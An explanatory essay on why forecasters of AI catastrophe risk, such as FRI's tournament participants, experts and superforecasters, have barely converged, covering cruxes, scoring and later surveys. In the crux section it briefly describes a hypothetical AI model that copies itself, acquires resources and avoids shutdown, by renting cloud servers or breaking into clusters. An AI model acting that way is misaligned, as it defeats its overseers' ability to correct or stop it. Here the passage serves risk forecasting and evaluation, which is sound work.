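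Because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell whether METR's remaining differences with Anthropic come from the evidence or from how each interpreted it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. In future reviews, METR could publish one estimate after reading the developer's private report and another after seeing the rest of the data. Readers would then know how much the redacted evidence changed METR's estimate.

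## Have forecasters of AI risk moved closer together since 2022?

Studies since 2022 show hardly any convergence among forecasters on the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Experts and generalists have moved closer together on a related question, how much AI will change society by 2040. Forecasters estimating the chance of catastrophe have much less evidence than Anthropic and METR, which were judging existing models and had seen much of the same data by November.

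### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or biological threats, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. Participants discussed the questions in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. FRI offered prizes for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

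FRI couldn't reward participants for accurate forecasts about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring for distant dates. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and closer predictions scored higher.

A post Hadshar wrote with FRI about the tournament's AI forecasts gives each group's median probability that AI causes human extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

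| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 5.30 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 3.61 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 2.09 |

For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians for 2100 were 2.13% and 12%.

The gap between the superforecasters' and experts' estimates is wider in percentage points for later dates, but narrower in log odds. The experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only 8 times for 2100. So part of the disagreement is about when AI becomes dangerous.

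Different expectations about when human-level AI will arrive explain little of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The gap in log odds fell only from 2.20 to 1.84, so most of the disagreement was about what happens once such systems exist.

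The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians sifting through evidence. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

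The result is less puzzling if the participants had different priors. Ana and Ben shared all their test results and neither was biased, yet the gap between their priors remained. The tournament's participants also had very little evidence about 2100 to share. Karger and colleagues may be right about confirmation bias, but a failure to converge isn't enough to show it.

The tournament's format may have made agreement harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually concerned about AI. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and he didn't notice anyone in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, commenting on FRI's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten the question. Commenters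 also cite dropout rates of 19% among superforecasters and 51% among experts, so the experts who finished may not have been typical.

### Where forecasters had data

Experts and superforecasters gave closer answers on questions with a long historical record. According to Astral Codex Ten, experts put the chance of a severe natural pandemic by 2100 at 8%, and superforecasters put it at 4%. Their forecasts of global warming were nearly the same. Their large disagreements were about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe, and the gap in percentage points was largest for AI.

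The wording of a question can also affect estimates more than the evidence does. In a separate survey, FRI asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction, sometimes as a percentage and sometimes as odds such as "1 in 1,000". According to a commenter quoting the result on FRI's announcement, the odds format produced estimates six orders of magnitude lower. An FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the format probably affected tournament participants less, since the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could be as large as the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

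### Eight weeks of discussion

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a project that gave participants a much better chance to resolve their disagreement about AI. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

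*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports each group's median probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defines existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years.

| | Concerned | Sceptical | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 0.10% | 24.9 | 5.81 |
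| At the end | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 5.34 |

The gap between the sceptics' and the concerned group's estimates shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log odds. A sceptic would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to reach the concerned group's estimate at the start, and would still have needed a ratio of 208 at the end.

Even this movement came partly from outside news rather than persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned without joining the project.

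Rosenberg and colleagues considered several explanations for the lasting gap. They found moderate evidence that it wasn't caused by a lack of effort or understanding, because the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says there is no evidence that the groups would have agreed after 1,000 hours when they hadn't after 50 to 100.

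The two groups were also closer on some other questions than on their headline estimates. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or wellbeing, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group gave 40%, a gap of only 0.44 in log odds. But the median sceptic expected that in 2450 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

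The two groups agree partly because this question is broader. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly impossible can still expect AI to make many people miserable over a thousand years. But the agreement also suggests that many of the sceptics were more confident that change would be slow than that AI would be safe. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the groups' different views to starting assumptions that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. No test of a model provides direct evidence about which starting point is better.

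### How to score a crux

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that will be resolved soon (usually by 2030 in this project) and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the distant risk. FRI scored each candidate crux in two ways.

The first score, the value of information, measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. FRI compares it with the score for the most informative answer possible, an oracle saying whether AI will cause the catastrophe. In one example, a concerned participant starts at 25% and gives the crux a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't.

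Entropy is a standard way to measure how uncertain someone with probability p is:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A 25% forecast has an entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of 0.562 nats. After the crux resolves, the entropy will be 0.232 or 0.608, with a probability-weighted average of 0.533. The crux therefore removes an average of 0.029, about 5% of the 0.562 that the oracle would remove. The same calculation gives 9% for FRI's sceptical example, someone who starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. FRI reports that at least half of each group had some question at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

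The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much learning the answer to a question would change the gap between two people's forecasts. The shared crux that scored best was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, learning the answer would narrow the gap for the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5, or by about 5%.

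To see why the figure is so low, suppose Ana starts with the concerned group's risk estimate of 25% and Ben with the sceptics' 0.1%. Ana gives the METR finding a 40% chance, a number invented for this example. Ben follows the sceptics, who, according to Karger, gave the finding about a 1% chance and would have raised their risk estimate to 1% if it happened.

| METR's finding | Ana | Ben | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log odds |
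|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 25% | 0.10% | 24.9 | 5.81 |
| Dangerous abilities | 28% | 1.0% | 27.0 | 3.65 |
| No such abilities | 23% | 0.09% | 22.9 | 5.79 |

The average of Ana's and Ben's probabilities for the finding is 20.5%. At that probability, the expected gap is 23.7 points, about 5% smaller than today's.

The average of a person's possible later estimates, weighted by how likely they think each one is, must equal their current estimate. So if Ana and Ben agreed on how likely the finding was, and Ana's estimate stayed above Ben's either way, the average gap afterwards would be exactly today's 24.9 points. A crux can narrow the expected gap in percentage points only when two people disagree about how likely it is to happen, because then at least one of them will be surprised. The result also has to change someone's estimate a lot. Most of Ana's 25% doesn't depend on what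 METR finds by 2030, and Ben's estimate would rise tenfold but only reach 1%.

Ben's tenfold rise is by far the largest update in the table. It closes more than a third of the gap between him and Ana in log odds, but the same finding moves them further apart in percentage points. FRI's 5% is therefore a fair measure of how far the two numbers would approach each other, though it reflects little of the effect of evidence that would greatly alarm a sceptic.

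The groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes (questions whose answers would change their forecasts) were about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. FRI thinks this is mainly because trusted colleagues would only change their minds if they had learned something important, though simple deference to peers would produce the same result.

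Even a good crux needs clear resolution criteria. Without them, Ana and Ben could reach 2030 and disagree about whether their crux had happened. A reader of FRI's summary asked what "avoiding being deactivated" meant. It could mean renting servers from several cloud companies so that copies survive, or breaking into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. Anthropic and METR had the same trouble in 2026 with the threshold for doubling the pace of research.

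### What the first scored forecasts showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three were about scores on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was about an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

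| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view by 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because the same general improvement in language models drove all of them. If they are counted as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1.

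Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' expectations of faster change made them less accurate on some questions outside AI. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected far too much carbon capture, the experts more so. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which happened to be right for AI.

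FRI then compared people's short-run scores with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations that were all close to zero. Three years of results therefore provided almost no evidence about whether to trust the 3% or the 0.38%. Part of the reason is that benchmark scores are evidence of how fast AI is improving, while answers to the AGI question suggested that the groups disagreed mainly about what happens afterwards. Another part may be that 38 questions are too few. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

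More results will arrive in 2030, but waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a poor way to settle the question. Suppose an observer initially finds the concerned group's estimate of 20% and the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% equally credible, and no catastrophe happens by 2100. The concerned group gave that outcome a probability of 80% and the sceptics gave it 99.88%, so the observer should still give the concerned group's view a 44% chance of being right.

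It is also unclear how far the tournament's estimates have moved since. Astral Codex Ten reports that FRI went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they mostly kept their forecasts. The estimate for an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. During the same period, the concerned group in FRI's second project was lowering its estimates.

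### Agreement about impact

FRI surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for events like the rise of humans.

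The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level for people who answered both times.

| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by more than half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups' estimates rose, and the superforecasters' rose faster. One would expect this if the two groups had underestimated AI by different amounts and then watched the same new models appear. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

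FRI publishes the results of each survey, so some of the narrowing may have come from superforecasters seeing the experts' earlier answers and moving towards them. The averages also leave out most of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 LEAP survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

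Experts used to have shorter timelines than superforecasters, but now superforecasters have the shorter ones. In spring 2026, assuming that most of the panel will agree this century that AGI exists, the median expert expected this agreement by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours, the median was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

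But a technology can have an enormous impact without causing a catastrophe, as agriculture did. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts. The two groups may now agree about how much AI will matter but still disagree about its danger as much as they did in 2022. The survey's published highlights include no estimates of the risk of extinction or catastrophe, so they can't show whether that disagreement has changed.

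Experts and superforecasters also gave almost the same forecast for METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, 3.4 and 3.5 hours. Both forecasts were probably too low, because METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left.

### One lecture and several kinds of listener

A newer study shows people's risk estimates moving apart after they heard the same arguments. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave to the same survey before and after the event. The survey asked for the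 probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that developers proceed largely unimpeded.

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

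The median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Before the event, people's estimates had no significant relation to their prior knowledge. Afterwards, people with less prior knowledge gave higher estimates, so the event had moved apart groups that had been close together.

A Bayesian audience could do this, because newcomers were hearing the case for the first time, while someone who had read a great deal about it had already updated on most of the arguments and shouldn't count them twice. The experts may also have got more out of Kestin's counterarguments, as the study suggests, but only two of the ten changed their answers, which is very weak evidence.

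Pressure to agree with a persuasive speaker could also explain the changes, even though the poll was anonymous, and newcomers may have felt it most. Nobody checked whether the changes lasted, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. The audience was also far from typical, since it had chosen to attend a talk with that title. Its median estimate before the event was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

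### Do these probabilities mean anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should ignore all these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and that none works for extinction by AI.

The forecaster could count how often similar events have happened, as a car insurer does, but nothing similar has happened. They could calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids because small impacts are common and physics connects them to large ones, but nobody has such a theory for AI and governments. Or they could point to their record on other questions.

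Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on forecasters' track records. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it. The second does too, but never goes below 1%, so they overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. The two differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and even there their scores differ little. FRI had 38 questions, but it would take about a hundred million resolved questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

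Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters probably overestimate the risk, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. They also warn that the tournament's published medians could anchor later forecasters' estimates. Estimates would then converge without anyone having learned anything, as Ana's and Ben's did when each moved towards the other's number. In 2026, more than two years after their essay appeared, they reposted it, saying that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They don't object to AI forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

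In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but that it would describe today's technology, while people are worried about future AI.

Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus and used to work at FRI, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", but readers can't tell what they mean by negligible. She also thinks the changes in people's estimates are more useful than the levels. In her example, one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%. After an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day, they move to one in a thousand and 10.2%. Only the first person was surprised, because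 they had given such an attack a 1% chance and the second had given it 80%.

The first person's numbers are inconsistent. Someone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and would then put the risk at one in a thousand, must already put it at one in 100,000 or more, which is at least ten times the figure they stated. This mistake supports Hickman's case, because anyone can find it with one multiplication, and nobody could have found it if the person had said "negligible" and "somewhat worrying".

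The podcast Doom Debates was harsher in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), calling the essay a simple misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning. That seems unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They argue that governments need reasons they can explain to the people their policies burden. A reader of the essay made a better objection, pointing out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would increase it.

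They are right that the level of any single estimate deserves little trust. FRI found that asking for estimates as odds changed the answers, and it found no link between forecasters' accuracy and their risk estimates. But the sceptics in 2023 named a finding that would raise their estimate tenfold, which they would have had no particular reason to do if the estimates only reflected moods.

Policymakers may also need less agreement than the estimates suggest. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, or a $50 billion budget among the risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share in every case except the superforecasters' final answer on the $50 billion, when they put nuclear war first.
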